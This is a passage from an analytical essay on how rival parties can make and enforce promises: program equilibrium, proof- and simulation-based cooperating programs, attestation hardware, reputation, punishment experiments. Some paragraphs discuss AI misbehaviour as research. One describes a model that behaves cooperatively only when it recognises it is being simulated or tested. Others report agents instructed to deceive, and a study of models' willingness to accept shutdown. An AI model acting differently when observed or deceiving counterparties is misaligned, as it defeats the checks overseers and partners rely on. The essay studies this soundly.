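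The farmer's pledge works because his neighbour acts first and the farmer has bound himself to respond, whereas the two clubs at the fair choose at the same time. Suppose Emacs publicly gives away its booth, so that it can only do logistics. With hostility at w = 0.5, Vi now gets 10 by helping and 20 by working on its own booth, so it chooses the booth, and Emacs ends up with −2.5 instead of 7.5. Vi fully believes Emacs's commitment and takes advantage of it. The same kind of sacrifice would have worked in the stag hunt, because a hunter who is sure of his partner wants to join him.

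### Promises that depend on promises

Emacs does better if it can commit to helping only if Vi helps, since Vi then loses that help by staying at its booth. But Emacs can't wait to see what Vi does, so its promise has to depend on what Vi has promised. Promises that depend on each other can go wrong. If each club promises to do whatever the other does, they keep their promises if both help, but also if neither does. If Emacs promises to match Vi and Vi promises to do the opposite of Emacs, they can't both keep their promises.

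Kalai and colleagues avoid this circularity by having each player choose a device, a fixed rule that picks an action based on the other player's device. Every pair of devices then leads to definite actions. They prove that in a two-player game, simple devices can support any feasible outcome as an equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to minimize its payoff. For the clubs at w = 0.5, that minimum is 7.5.

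The theorem also covers unequal deals. Suppose the devices have Vi always help and Emacs help 85% of the time, with each club going to its booth if the other picks a different device. Emacs then averages 11.5 and Vi about 8.1. Vi accepts this because refusing would leave it with 7.5. Mutual neglect remains an equilibrium too, since a club can't gain by helping when its rival has committed to going to its own booth. Conditional commitments let the parties keep a deal, but the parties still have to choose which one.

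### Programs that read each other

A computer program can serve as a commitment device. Each player submits a program that chooses for it, and each program receives the other's text before choosing. The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this approach program equilibrium in 2004. R. Preston McAfee had described the idea in 1984, and others rediscovered it in between.

The simplest cooperative program for the clubs is "help if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise work on own booth". If both clubs submit it, both help and get 10 each at w = 0.5. If Vi submits anything else, Emacs's program works on its own booth, and Vi gets at most 7.5. Neither club gains by switching, so mutual help is an equilibrium even though the clubs play only once and have no court or reputation to worry about. Each program can read the other, whereas Gauthier's constrained maximisers had to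 guess each other's dispositions.

But exact matching is brittle. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* that if someone from a different community writes a slightly different version, the two programs will defect against each other. An extra space is enough to cause this, and so is writing "if the programs differ, work on own booth, otherwise help", which means the same thing. The clubs could agree on the exact text beforehand, but agents built by different people at different times may not have had the chance.

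Looser textual checks are easy to fool. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld described an early tournament in which many programs searched their opponents' code for particular words. As he remembers it, the winner contained those words and defected anyway.

### Proofs and simulations

A sturdier program would respond to what the other program does, however it is written. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that search for mathematical proofs about each other. In the clubs example, such a program helps if it can prove that the other program will help it, and otherwise works on its own booth.

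When two of these programs meet, both help, even though each one's choice depends on the other's. Let H be the statement that both help. If H had a proof, each program would find it, conclude that the other helps, and help, which would make H true. So one can prove the sentence "if H is provable, then H is true". The logician Martin Löb proved that whenever one can prove such a sentence about a statement, one can also prove the statement itself. H therefore has a proof, both programs find it, and both help.

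Spacing and wording no longer matter, and a cheat can't exploit the program, because the program never helps without a proof that the other will. A real program can't search forever, but Andrew Critch showed in 2019 that the argument still works if each program checks only proofs up to some sufficient length, which can differ between the two. But if each program instead searched for a proof that the other will work on its own booth, and did the same if it found one, the same theorem implies that both would work on their own booths.

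The more serious difficulty is that many programs are too complicated to prove anything about. Cooper and colleagues note that it may be impossible to prove what a large neural network will output. One can still run the network, so the obvious program would simulate the other club's program and copy what it does, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a program that avoids an endless loop of simulations in the same way as Di Giovanni and Clifton's programs. It cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise simulates the other program and copies its move. When two of these programs meet, each may simulate the other simulating it, and so on, but eventually one of the simulated programs cooperates outright. Each program above it copies that move, so both original programs cooperate. Oesterheld compares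 this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the other player's last move.

The outright cooperation gives cheats an opening, so ε has to be small. Suppose Vi submits a program that always works on its booth. Emacs's program helps it with probability ε, and otherwise sees it go to the booth and does the same. With the usual payoffs T for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, Vi expects

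εT + (1 − ε)P.

It would have got R by submitting Oesterheld's program. Mutual cooperation is therefore stable if

R ≥ εT + (1 − ε)P, so ε ≤ (R − P)/(T − P).

For the clubs, the limit is 5/10 = 0.5 at w = 0, 2.5/12.5 = 0.2 at w = 0.5, and about 0.034 at w = 0.9. Vi can't gain by helping only some of the time either, because Emacs's help falls in proportion.

A smaller ε also means more computation. Each program runs (1 − ε)/ε nested simulations on average, which is 1, 4 and 28 at these limits. Oesterheld suggests that a program could take shortcuts when it recognises this pattern.

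*A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that Oesterheld's program and several proof-based programs also cooperate with each other in every pairing, while the exact-match program cooperates with none of them. For example, one proof-based program helps if it can prove "if I help, the other helps". This is easy to prove about Oesterheld's program, which either helps outright or copies what the other program does. Parties may therefore be able to cooperate without having agreed on a design, though both must still have chosen a conditional program.

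Simulation is harder with three players. If each program simulates both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every simulation starts 2(1 − ε) new ones on average, and for ε below one half the process may never finish. A program also can't determine whether a player who defects defected first or was punishing the third player. Cooper and colleagues solve both problems by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which fixes how deep the simulations go and gives each program access to the whole simulated history. They also prove that without shared random numbers, simulation can't support every outcome that exact matching can.

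Some people also object that Oesterheld's program is too kind because it helps a Vi program that would have helped unconditionally. At w = 0.5, Emacs could have taken 20 instead of 10. A variant called PrudentBot avoids this by cooperating only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against a program that always defects. Oesterheld replied to Filan that exploiting an apparently naive program can be a mistake. Its author may have chosen at random between that program and others that check how an opponent treats the naive one, so an opponent that exploits it loses the cooperation of the others.

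All this assumes that the parties are willing to show each other their programs. Oesterheld gives the example of a charity that publishes the code it uses to allocate its donations. Rebecca's gun-rights group and Christopher's gun-control group could publish their code in the same way to carry out their trade. Trading firms keep their programs secret because trading is close to zero-sum. Very hostile parties also have reason to keep theirs secret, since they would gain little from a deal and an opponent who understood their programs could do them serious harm.

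### Language models that write and read programs

Until recently, people wrote the programs for these games by hand. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested whether language models could write them. In the first test, models read the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and had to predict whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time, and 84% after the researchers replaced nearly all the names in the code with meaningless strings. Strategies that used randomness were harder to predict.

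The clubs would need to judge each other's code accurately, especially when w is high. As a rough calculation, suppose Emacs helps whenever it judges from Vi's code that Vi will help, and judges correctly with probability a. Submitting an honest program instead of a cheating one raises Vi's chance of getting help from 1 − a to a. At w = 0.5, that help is worth 12.5 to Vi, and helping Emacs leaves Vi 10 worse off. Honesty is then the better choice only if 12.5(2a − 1) ≥ 10, or a ≥ 90%. The required accuracy is 75% at w = 0 and about 98% at w = 0.9.

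An accuracy of 88% would therefore be enough for indifferent clubs and slightly too low for moderately hostile ones. Newer models probably read code better. But nobody wrote the strategies in the test to fool a language model. The test also counts both tit for tat and a strategy that cooperates with everyone as cooperative, and a club has to tell those two apart to know whether its own good behaviour matters.

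Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had pairs of agents running on the model Kimi K2 play ten rounds. In each round, both agents submitted programs, which played a ten-move game against each other. Each agent could study its opponent's previous program before writing its next one. The researchers told some agents to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to use deception where it helped. Only the deceptive agents used feints much, and they did not do much better than their opponents. The honest agents lost a little to the other two types.

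This is weaker evidence for program equilibrium than it may seem, because the programs inspected their opponents' code most in the first round and much less afterwards, as the agents learned to respond to past behaviour instead. In the prisoner's dilemma they moved towards simple versions of tit for tat, which doesn't require access to code. When the researchers simulated competition between the three types over many generations, honest agents could persist in the prisoner's dilemma, but so could deceptive ones. In a more complicated game about collecting coins on a grid, plain payoff maximisers displaced both.

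Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) approach the same idea through machine learning in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*. One neural network can't make much sense of another's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so they have a language model write each agent's strategy as readable code. The model then improves that code in response to the other agent's code, using the payoffs and the results of software tests as feedback. They report success in several coordination games and in a task where agents forage together. The players in such games mostly want the same thing, so the results provide little evidence about agents that would gain by cheating.

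Both projects suggest that a practical way for an AI agent to commit itself is to write a short program and hand the decision over to it. The other side then only has to understand the program. This could work for splitting donations or answering a standard offer, but not for a decision that needs the model's full judgement, because no short program contains it.

### Checking what a neural network will do

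For those decisions, the other side has to rely on the network, so it would first want to know which network is running. A developer can run the weights file through a function that produces a short fingerprint, called a hash. Changing any weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file with the same hash. If Emacs's developer publishes the hash before the fair, Vi can later check whether a file is the one the developer hashed. Cryptographers call this a commitment, but it binds the developer only to a file, and the network that makes the decisions may use a different one.

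Special hardware can close part of this gap. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that the computer's owner can't look into or alter. The chip can issue a signed statement, called a remote attestation, that gives the hash of the model running inside. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites tests on Nvidia's Hopper chips in which this protection slowed performance by no more than 7%, so it is practical for large models. It also lists attacks in which researchers extracted secrets from such chips by observing cache timing or patterns of memory use. An attacker who obtained a signing key could forge attestations. Two rival states would also have to agree on a chip maker they both trusted.

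A cryptographic proof that a particular network produced a particular output requires no trust in the chip. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023) reported in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* that such proofs were possible for networks the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, at 10 to 20 times the normal running time. Today's leading models are far larger, so proving every decision would take a lot of computation even with better methods.

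The usual alternative is to accept claims without proof and penalise the ones that turn out to be false. This fails when a single cheat can gain more than the penalty. Sun and colleagues mention exploits of this kind that led to losses of $20 million. They add that an intermediary that vouches for the parties' models may take bribes to misreport, because no single party has the evidence to expose it.

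Even a perfect attestation leaves out much of what Vi wants to know. The same model behaves differently under different instructions, so the attestation would have to cover its instructions, tools and memory, and rule out later updates. Emacs could also send a verified agent to help with logistics while its members keep working on the booth, so an agent's commitment is credible only to the extent that its principal can't get around it by acting in some other way.

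Suppose all of that is settled and Vi can run an exact copy of Emacs's model. Oesterheld's program then looks promising, because it only has to run the other side, not understand it. But the copy must not be able to tell that it is in a simulation. Imagine Emacs's model helps when it recognises a simulation and goes to its booth otherwise. If it recognises a fifth of simulations, Vi helps it more than a fifth of the time, counting the times Vi helps outright. At w = 0.5, cheating then does better than honesty, however small ε is. Two short programs are unlikely to have this problem, but a capable model that has learned what tests look like might.

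Schlegel and Sun propose a different use of the same hardware, in which an agent commits to forget. In their example, a spy wants to sell a list of names. The buyer won't pay without checking the list, but once he has read it, he has no reason to pay. The spy can safely show the list to an AI agent inside a protected environment that erases the agent's memory unless it buys.

Forgetting is another way to gain by losing an option. It would help the country that kept inspectors out because they would discover a weak point in its defences. An inspecting agent could report the strength of the army and forget everything else. Unlike conditional disclosure, where a party reveals its secrets only to a program that won't misuse them, this would protect the secrets even if the inspector had bad intentions, because it can't misuse what it no longer knows. But the guarantee covers only what happens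 inside the protected environment. A copy of the agent that left by another route, or a person watching the inspection, would still remember.

### Moral restrictions as a promise

An AI that refuses to cheat is a commitment device for whoever uses it. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models what happens when people can choose such an AI. People meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma once through their AI agents. Some are selfish. The others are conditional cooperators, who get enough extra satisfaction from mutual cooperation to prefer it to cheating, but who defect if they expect the other side to. Each person picks either a "moral" AI, which can only cooperate, or an unconstrained one. They can see each other's choice of AI but not each other's type.

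In the paper's example, the payoffs are 5 for defecting alone (T), 3 for mutual cooperation (R), 1 for mutual defection (P) and 0 for cooperating alone (S). Conditional cooperators also get an extra 3 in satisfaction from mutual cooperation. Without moral AI, they cooperate only if they make up at least half of the population. With it, some of them cooperate once they make up more than a sixth.

Suppose conditional cooperators make up a third of the population. By Ao and Wu's formulas, 60% of them then choose the moral AI, and the other 40% keep an unconstrained AI but cooperate whenever they meet a moral one. Selfish people cheat the moral AIs they meet, and their average material payoff is 1.8, compared with 1.16 for conditional cooperators. Without the technology, nobody would have cooperated and everyone would have got 1.

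Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The share of conditional cooperators therefore falls until it reaches a sixth, when nobody wants the moral AI any more. If people can't always see which AI the other side uses, the moral AI is less valuable, so demand for it ends earlier and more conditional cooperators remain. If the moral AI's restrictions occasionally fail, it becomes slightly more attractive to its users, and the share of conditional cooperators falls further.

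The moral AI's weakness is that it cooperates with everyone, including people who have made no commitment in return. Selfish people could not exploit an AI that cooperated only with those who had also committed. Ao and Wu find something close to this when they let people refuse to deal with each other. In one equilibrium, everyone uses the moral AI and turns away anyone who doesn't, both types earn 3, and the erosion stops, but other equilibria still favour selfish people.

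The long-run prediction also depends on an assumption, not tested in the model, that preferences spread according to the payoffs they bring. People imitate success, but their moral dispositions also come from upbringing and belief, and may change much more slowly than AI products. The model is a good reason for developers to make an AI's cooperation conditional, but only weak evidence that honest AI will disappear.

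### Promises to those with bad aims

Most promises aren't backed by a commitment device, so it also matters whether people think they ought to keep their word to an opponent. Suppose the Vi club has done its hour of logistics, and a member of the Emacs club says that her club owes nothing to people who make the world worse.

In *On Duties*, Cicero thought that nobody had to pay a ransom promised to pirates, even under oath, because pirates are the enemies of everyone and have no part in the law of war. But he admired the Roman general Regulus for keeping his oath to Carthage. The Carthaginians had captured Regulus and let him go to Rome to negotiate a prisoner exchange after he swore to return. He advised the Senate against the exchange and then went back to Carthage, where, according to the story, his captors tortured him to death. Cicero did not think highly of Carthage's aims, but he thought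 the oath was binding because Carthage, unlike the pirates, made war and treaties with Rome under shared rules.

On this view, the Emacs member's excuse fails, and there are other reasons to reject it. She knew what Vi stood for when her club made the deal, and the harm she sees in Vi's signups had already been taken into account. Vi then gave up its hour because it relied on her club's word. For Scanlon, the obligation comes from the assurance itself and would hold even if Vi had not yet acted on it. In his view, someone who deliberately assures another person that she will do something, knowing that he wants the assurance, must do it whether or not she shares his aims, unless he releases her or she has some special justification.

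The same applies to a developer that offers an AI system resources if the system admits it has been hiding its aims. If those aims turn out to be bad, the developer can't use surprise as an excuse for breaking its promise, because it made the offer to systems with such aims. Someone who judges acts only by their results may still see a case for breaking it, but they should count the effect on every later system that learns the promise was broken.

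A club can have a better excuse for breaking a promise if doing what it promised would cause harm. In Plato's *Republic*, a man borrows weapons from a friend who later goes mad and asks for them back, and everyone agrees that he shouldn't return them. Likewise, if Emacs has promised Vi its mailing list and discovers that Vi plans to harass the people on it, Emacs shouldn't hand it over. Emacs still owes Vi something for the hour, and could repay it in a harmless way. A club that uses the other's wickedness as an excuse and keeps the benefit without repaying it is behaving like Hobbes's Foole.

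Changed circumstances can also release a party, but international law deliberately makes this difficult. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), a state can withdraw on this ground only if the parties didn't foresee the change, the old circumstances were an essential basis of their consent, and the change radically transforms what the state still has to do. It can't invoke a change caused by its own breach. Emacs has a reasonable claim to renegotiate if the fair moves to another city and an hour's help now takes a weekend, but not if it has merely come to dislike Vi more. People's opinions of their opponents worsen easily, and a promise that lapsed whenever this happened would give an opponent very little assurance.

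A program that carries out an agreement automatically can't make such judgements, so its programmers have to write the exceptions in advance. Each exception makes the other side less sure that the promise will be kept. Suppose Vi helps first and Emacs has bound itself to return the help unless an exception applies. At w = 0.5, Vi loses 10 by helping and gains 12.5 if Emacs helps back, so the deal is worthwhile for Vi only if the chance of an exception is below 20%. A clause about a fire in the hall adds very little to that chance, because fires are rare and both clubs would know about one, but a clause that excuses Emacs "for good reason" could raise it to 20% by itself.

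## Enforcement by the parties: repetition, reputation and punishment

If Hume's two farmers expected to be neighbours for many harvests, they wouldn't need to leave a horse with the parson. Each would help today because refusing would lose him the other's help in later years. Enforcement means consequences that make it unprofitable to break an agreement, and the parties can often impose these themselves. They can stop cooperating, warn others, or accept a loss to make the offender worse off.

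### How future dealings enforce present ones

Suppose that after every fair there is a probability δ of another one, and that both clubs follow the same rule: help until the other club fails to, then work on your own booth forever. Game theorists call this rule grim trigger. With the usual payoffs T for defecting alone, R for mutual cooperation and P for mutual defection, a club that keeps helping expects R at this fair, δR from the next, δ²R from the one after, and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A club that defects gets T once and P at every later fair. Keeping the agreement is at least as good if

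R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ), so δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

In the two-club game this becomes

δ ≥ (5 + 10w)/(10 + 5w),

where w is again each club's hostility to the other. The threshold rises with w, so hostile clubs need a longer future together:

| Hostility w | Lowest δ that deters a breach | Average number of fairs at that δ | Fairs of punishment needed if δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
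| 0.5 | 0.8 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 29 | no number is enough |
| 1 | 1 | unlimited | no number is enough |

The last column is for a milder rule, under which the clubs neglect each other for a fixed number of fairs after a breach and then help again.

Impatience has the same effect as a shorter future. If there is a 90% chance of another fair but the clubs value next year's signups at only 85% of this year's, the effective δ is 0.765, below the 0.8 required at w = 0.5. Secrecy raises the required δ. If a breach is discovered only half the time, it rises from 0.8 to about 0.89.

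The argument fails if both clubs know which fair will be the last. Neither has a reason to help at that fair, whatever happened at the one before, so they have no reason to help at the earlier one either. The same reasoning applies to every fair before that. A party that expects to win outright, or to become too strong to need the other, has a similar reason not to cooperate.

Returning to the booth is a believable threat because it is a club's best response when its rival is doing the same. But it hurts both clubs, and after a breach Vi can propose that they forget the breach and start again. If Vi knows that Emacs would agree, the threat won't deter Vi from breaching. A fixed period of punishment is easier to stick to than a permanent one, since both sides can see when it will end.

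### What the folk theorem adds

Repetition can support other arrangements besides mutual help. According to the folk theorem, sufficiently patient players can sustain any feasible average payoffs that give each player more than it could secure if the others tried to minimize its payoff. Kalai and colleagues obtained essentially the same outcomes with commitment devices, but in a repeated game the players need only a long enough future and the ability to observe each other's past moves.

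An unequal deal requires more patience from the party that gains less. In the unequal deal described in the last section, at w = 0.5, Vi always helps and Emacs helps 85% of the time. Vi gains only about 0.6 points per fair from it, compared with 2.5 from equal help, so δ has to be at least 0.94 to keep Vi from cheating. Unequal deals can last, but they break down sooner than equal ones when the future becomes uncertain.

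*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which compares ways to get AI agents to cooperate, gives a version of the theorem that also covers reputation. Repetition or reputation can support any outcome that every player prefers to some equilibrium of the single game, and can do so in an equilibrium where the players would want to carry out their threats.

Neither version of the theorem guarantees that the players will cooperate, and mutual neglect remains an equilibrium however long the clubs expect to keep meeting. A group can also get stuck with a custom that none of its members like, if they punish anyone who breaks it and anyone who refuses to punish. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson made this point in the title of a 1992 paper, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

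### Reputation among strangers

If two agents will never meet again, later partners can punish the one that defects. This is indirect reciprocity, in which people help those who have helped others. As Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) recount in *Dissociative Identity*, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund showed that it can sustain cooperation only if the probability q of knowing a partner's record is greater than c/b, where c is what the helper gives up and b is what the recipient gains.

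For clubs that meet a different rival at each fair, c is 5 + 10w and b is 10 + 5w, so q must exceed the same fraction that δ had to exceed. At w = 0.5, a club must know the records of more than 80% of the rivals it meets.

When a club refuses to help another, the record also has to show which club it refused and how that club had behaved before. Suppose Emacs refuses to help a club known to cheat. If the record lists only what Emacs did, Emacs will look like a cheat too, and others will refuse to help it. Tewolde and colleagues note that the extra detail also helps to expose second-order free riders, who cooperate with everyone and leave the burden of punishing cheats to others. However, people's behaviour seems to better fit simpler rules based only on what the partner did.

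Agents with conflicting values may also disagree about what counts as a good record. If Christopher breaks his deal with Rebecca and gives his $1,000 to gun control after all, his allies may think better of him and be keener to work with him. A record that both camps can use has to show only whether people kept the terms they agreed to, not whether the result was good. Even with such a record, Christopher has little to fear if he never expects to deal with anyone who would punish him.

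Cheats can escape a bad record by changing their name. To prevent this, a new name must set a club back by at least the 5 + 10w that it gains from one breach. Honest newcomers suffer the same setback because nobody can tell them from old cheats. Mutual help is worth 5(1 − w) a fair, so they need at least one fair to recover the loss at w = 0, four at w = 0.5 and 28 at w = 0.9. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick proved in 2001 that when names can be changed freely, no equilibrium does better than one that sets newcomers back in this way.

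### Who pays to punish

When two clubs deal only with each other, either can punish the other by withholding help. In a larger group, withholding help hurts loyal members along with the cheat. The group needs a penalty aimed only at the cheat, and someone has to make a sacrifice to impose it. Every member benefits when cheats fear punishment, no matter who imposes it, so each would rather leave the job to someone else. A purely self-interested member who won't meet the cheat again would never do it.

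People punish others even when it costs them money. In *Covenants with and without a Sword*, Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992) gave participants in groups of eight tokens to invest each round. Each token earned either a fixed 5 cents in a safe option or a share of a common pool whose returns fell as the group put more into it. Everyone was tempted to overinvest, just as fishermen are tempted to overfish a shared lake. In some versions, participants could pay a fee of 5 to 20 cents to fine another member 10 to 80 cents.

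Ostrom (1998), in *Coping with Tragedies of the Commons*, summarised the results for players with 25 tokens each. With neither talk nor fines, they earned −3% of the maximum, so they would have earned more by not using the pool. Fines alone raised earnings to 39%, but the fees and fines used up the gain. When the group could talk once before using fines, earnings reached 85%, or 69% after subtracting fees and fines. With repeated talk and no fines, earnings reached 62%.

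In another version, experienced players could decide as a group how much to invest, whether to have fines and how large to make them. Four of the six groups adopted an agreement with fines. They earned 93% of the maximum and broke their agreements only 4% of the time. The two groups that didn't reach an agreement earned 56% and defected 42% of the time. The groups chose whether to agree, so the four successful ones may have been more cooperative to begin with. The results still suggest that fines work best when people have agreed together on what the fines are for.

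Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter tested whether people would punish others when they could not expect to benefit later. In their 2002 experiment, 240 students played in groups of four that changed every round, so nobody met the same person twice. Each student had 20 units and could contribute any number of them to a project that paid every member 0.4 units for each unit contributed. Each contribution of one unit made the group as a whole 0.6 units richer but the contributor 0.6 units poorer. In half the rounds, students could then give up one unit to take three from someone else. About 84% of them did this at least once, mostly to people who had contributed less than average. Contributions rose over the rounds with punishment and fell over the rounds without it.

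Punishment can raise contributions without making the group better off, because it reduces the wealth of both the punisher and the punished. Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2004) concluded that such experiments usually show little or no net gain, because punishment is expensive and is sometimes aimed at the wrong people. Letting participants punish those who had punished the wrong people helped only partly, because some used the option to retaliate. But when Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton ran a similar game for 50 rounds, groups that could punish earned more than groups that couldn't, since a credible threat needs to be carried out less often.

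Some of the misdirected punishment falls on the people who cooperate most. Ostrom noticed a few participants taking "blind revenge" on those they suspected of having fined them. In 2008, Gächter and two colleagues reported the same kind of game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping each group together for ten rounds. In Boston and Melbourne, students punished almost only those who contributed less than they did. In Muscat and Athens, they punished free riders and those who matched or exceeded their own contributions about equally. Average contributions with punishment ranged from 18 of the 20 units in Boston to 5.7 in Athens, and were much lower in cities where students punished cooperators more. Such punishment was more common in countries with weaker civic norms and a weaker rule of law. A correlation across 16 student samples can't show that the norms were the cause, but the results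 do show that a power to punish isn't enough to produce cooperation.

The students in these experiments mostly didn't know each other and had no quarrel, but hostile parties can gain from punishment itself. Suppose Emacs can give up one signup to take three from Vi. At w = 0 this is a pure loss for Emacs, but at w = 0.5 it is a gain of half a point, because Emacs values Vi's loss at 1.5. Whenever w is above one third, Emacs gains by punishing Vi whether or not Vi has done anything wrong. This solves the problem of finding someone willing to bear the loss of punishing, but it also removes the deterrent, because Emacs will punish Vi however Vi behaves. Enemies who want to use penalties therefore have to make the punisher give up enough that nobody punishes for pleasure, or agree in advance on when penalties apply.

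### Whether AI agents can carry a reputation

Reputation can affect how language models treat each other. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), Siyue Ren and colleagues prompted agents in multi-agent systems (MASs) to form opinions of each other and to change their connections based on those opinions. They report that this prevented the breakdown of cooperation often seen in such groups. Tewolde and colleagues found that cooperation sustained by repetition deteriorated sharply when models kept changing partners.

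In *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI*, Perrault and Wilder (2026) tested whether models act differently when others will see their choices. They told each model that it earned credits by completing tasks, paid 10 credits a round to keep running, and would be shut down if its balance fell below zero. The model then chose whether to give credits, or tasks it tended to prefer, to itself or to another model. In the baseline version, the other model would never learn about the choice. In the public version, models it met later could see what it had chosen.

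OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and the Chinese model GLM 5.3 were more generous in public, which suggests that reputation can influence them. But publicity didn't make Sol less willing to let another model shut down in return for 100 credits. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 behaved much the same whether or not its choices were public, and mostly valued another model's credits as highly as its own, so reputation seems neither necessary nor useful for making it generous. But an agent that was just as generous to known cheats would be a second-order free rider, leaving other agents to do the punishing.

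The penalty for a bad reputation falls on whatever runs under the same name later, so it deters an agent only if the agent cares what happens to that successor. Perrault and Wilder found that Sol was often willing to be shut down so that another model could have 10,000 credits when they called that model its "continuation", but almost never when they called it a "fork" in an otherwise identical description. If one word can change how much a model cares about its successor, the threat of a bad reputation may deter it in some settings but not others. The credits were fictional, and GLM mentioned the possibility of a test or simulation in 19% of its baseline responses. Perrault and Wilder also warn that a change of framing can dramatically alter the results, so the study is better evidence of what can influence these models than of how they would behave in a real market.

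Other agents also need to know that the name still belongs to the same agent. Hu and colleagues describe three ways to evade a record. An operator can keep a trusted name but replace the model, instructions or tools behind it; discard a bad name and start a new copy; or clone a trusted agent and change the clone. An agent can also build a good record within hours through thousands of small deals, then cheat on a large one. At w = 0.5, a club gains 10 points from a breach at an ordinary fair. A long record of honesty at such fairs shows that the club can resist a temptation of 10 points, but it is weak evidence of how the club would behave at a fair a hundred times as large.

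Early registries already have these problems. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026) examined ERC-8004, a system for registering agents and their ratings on blockchains. Most registered identities were placeholders with no working agent, and operators widely used fake identities to manipulate ratings on all three blockchains studied. The paper recommends, among other measures, accepting ratings only for verifiable interactions and making influence over ratings more expensive when more is at stake. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) models an agent's choice between keeping its reputation and exploiting it for profit, and concludes that reputation alone may not prevent this when a new identity is cheap enough.

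One response is to tie the identity to the agent itself. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes combining fingerprints of an agent's model and behaviour with a cryptographic identity and a record of who is liable for it. But it is hard to decide how much an agent may change before it counts as a new one. If any update to the model starts a new record, honest developers lose their reputations every few months, and cheats can escape a bad record with a trivial change. If the record survives updates, a developer can build trust with one model and exploit it with another.

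Hu and colleagues conclude that reputation can't work for current language model agents, partly because these agents have no bodies and don't suffer when penalized. That conclusion is too strong, because the condition for δ requires only that an agent's choices respond to what it or its principal stands to lose. Companies have no bodies either, and they replace their staff and sell their names, yet many of them protect their reputations carefully. The argument about identity is much stronger, and it suggests attaching the record to the principal. When a Vi volunteer fails to put up the tables, Emacs cares only that the volunteer came from the Vi club. Requiring a large deposit from the principal also makes it expensive to start again under a new name. Hu and colleagues accept that deposits could make fake identities unprofitable, but they doubt that punishing operators is a general solution,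 because the connection between an agent and a responsible person can weaken. An agent that pays for its own computing and answers to nobody would have no principal to hold responsible.

### Punishing someone who rejects the norm

If Vi stops helping, Emacs is entitled to stop too. It owed its hour only because of the agreement, so Vi can't complain, whatever either club thinks of the other's editor. Taking something from Vi, for example by tearing down its posters, needs a stronger justification. The clubs could have created that justification by agreeing on a fine beforehand, as Ostrom's groups did. Vi then couldn't object that Emacs was imposing foreign values on it, because Vi had accepted the rule.

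Without an agreement, whether punishment is justified depends on what the punishment is and whom it protects. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that people may avoid someone whose way of life they despise, and warn others about him, but may not set out to punish him for conduct that harms nobody else. If Paul has never promised to give up meat, Victoria may therefore decline to eat with him, but she may not fine him for eating it unless the animals count as victims, which is what the two of them disagree about.

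People should not escape punishment simply by rejecting the norm. A slave trader who sees nothing wrong in his business has no right to be left alone, because the reason for stopping him is to protect the people he enslaves, whether or not he consents. But opponents of fur farming give the same reason for breaking into farms, and opponents of abortion have given it for attacking clinics. A party that wants to punish for this reason should ask whether it would accept its opponents applying the same rule according to their own beliefs. Emacs could accept a rule that lets clubs withdraw from those who break agreements, but not one that lets them sabotage anyone they think harmful, because Vi thinks Emacs is harmful. This test is too strict for slavery, where being right about the victims matters more than treating both sides alike. It makes more sense as a presumption against inflicting harm,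 which weakens as the cruelty becomes more extreme and the evidence for it clearer.

Mistakes are another reason to limit punishment. Suppose Vi did its hour of logistics, but a delivery company lost the tables and Emacs believes that Vi never ordered them. Under the fixed punishments needed at δ = 0.9, the clubs neglect each other for two fairs at w = 0 and six at w = 0.5. If all of those fairs take place, the mistake loses each club 10 signups in the first case and 30 in the second. Permanent punishment is worse. If each fair has a 95% chance of being followed by another and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the clubs can expect about 10 fairs of mutual help instead of 20.

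Emacs can reduce these losses by asking for an explanation first, or by overlooking a single failure. But a cheat can also blame the delivery company, so Emacs has to limit its forgiveness, especially where the temptation to cheat is greater. An explanation of what happened wouldn't have helped the agents trained by Stastny and colleagues. Those agents already knew what the other side had done, and punished moves that followed a different fair rule.

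Punishers are also poor judges of their own disputes. John Locke thought that everyone has a right to punish breaches of natural law where there is no government, but he expected self-love to make people partial and anger to make them punish too much. This was one of his main reasons for wanting a common judge. A punisher who values the other side's loss also has less reason to find out whether the accusation is true.

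## Enforcement by contract, mediator or court

Locke wanted a common judge because people punish badly in their own disputes. A third party can also change the game, so that two clubs that won't deal with each other again still have a reason to help each other at a single fair. It can fine a club that works on its own booth, make that club compensate the other, or make the decision for both.

### Fines, payments and mediators

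Suppose the organisers of the fair strike names off the signup list of any club that works on its own booth. A fine above 5 + 10w, where w is again a club's hostility to its rival, makes helping the better choice whatever the rival does. At w = 0.5 the fine has to exceed 10. If it is 11, the payoffs are:

| | Vi helps with logistics | Vi works on its booth |
|---|---|---|
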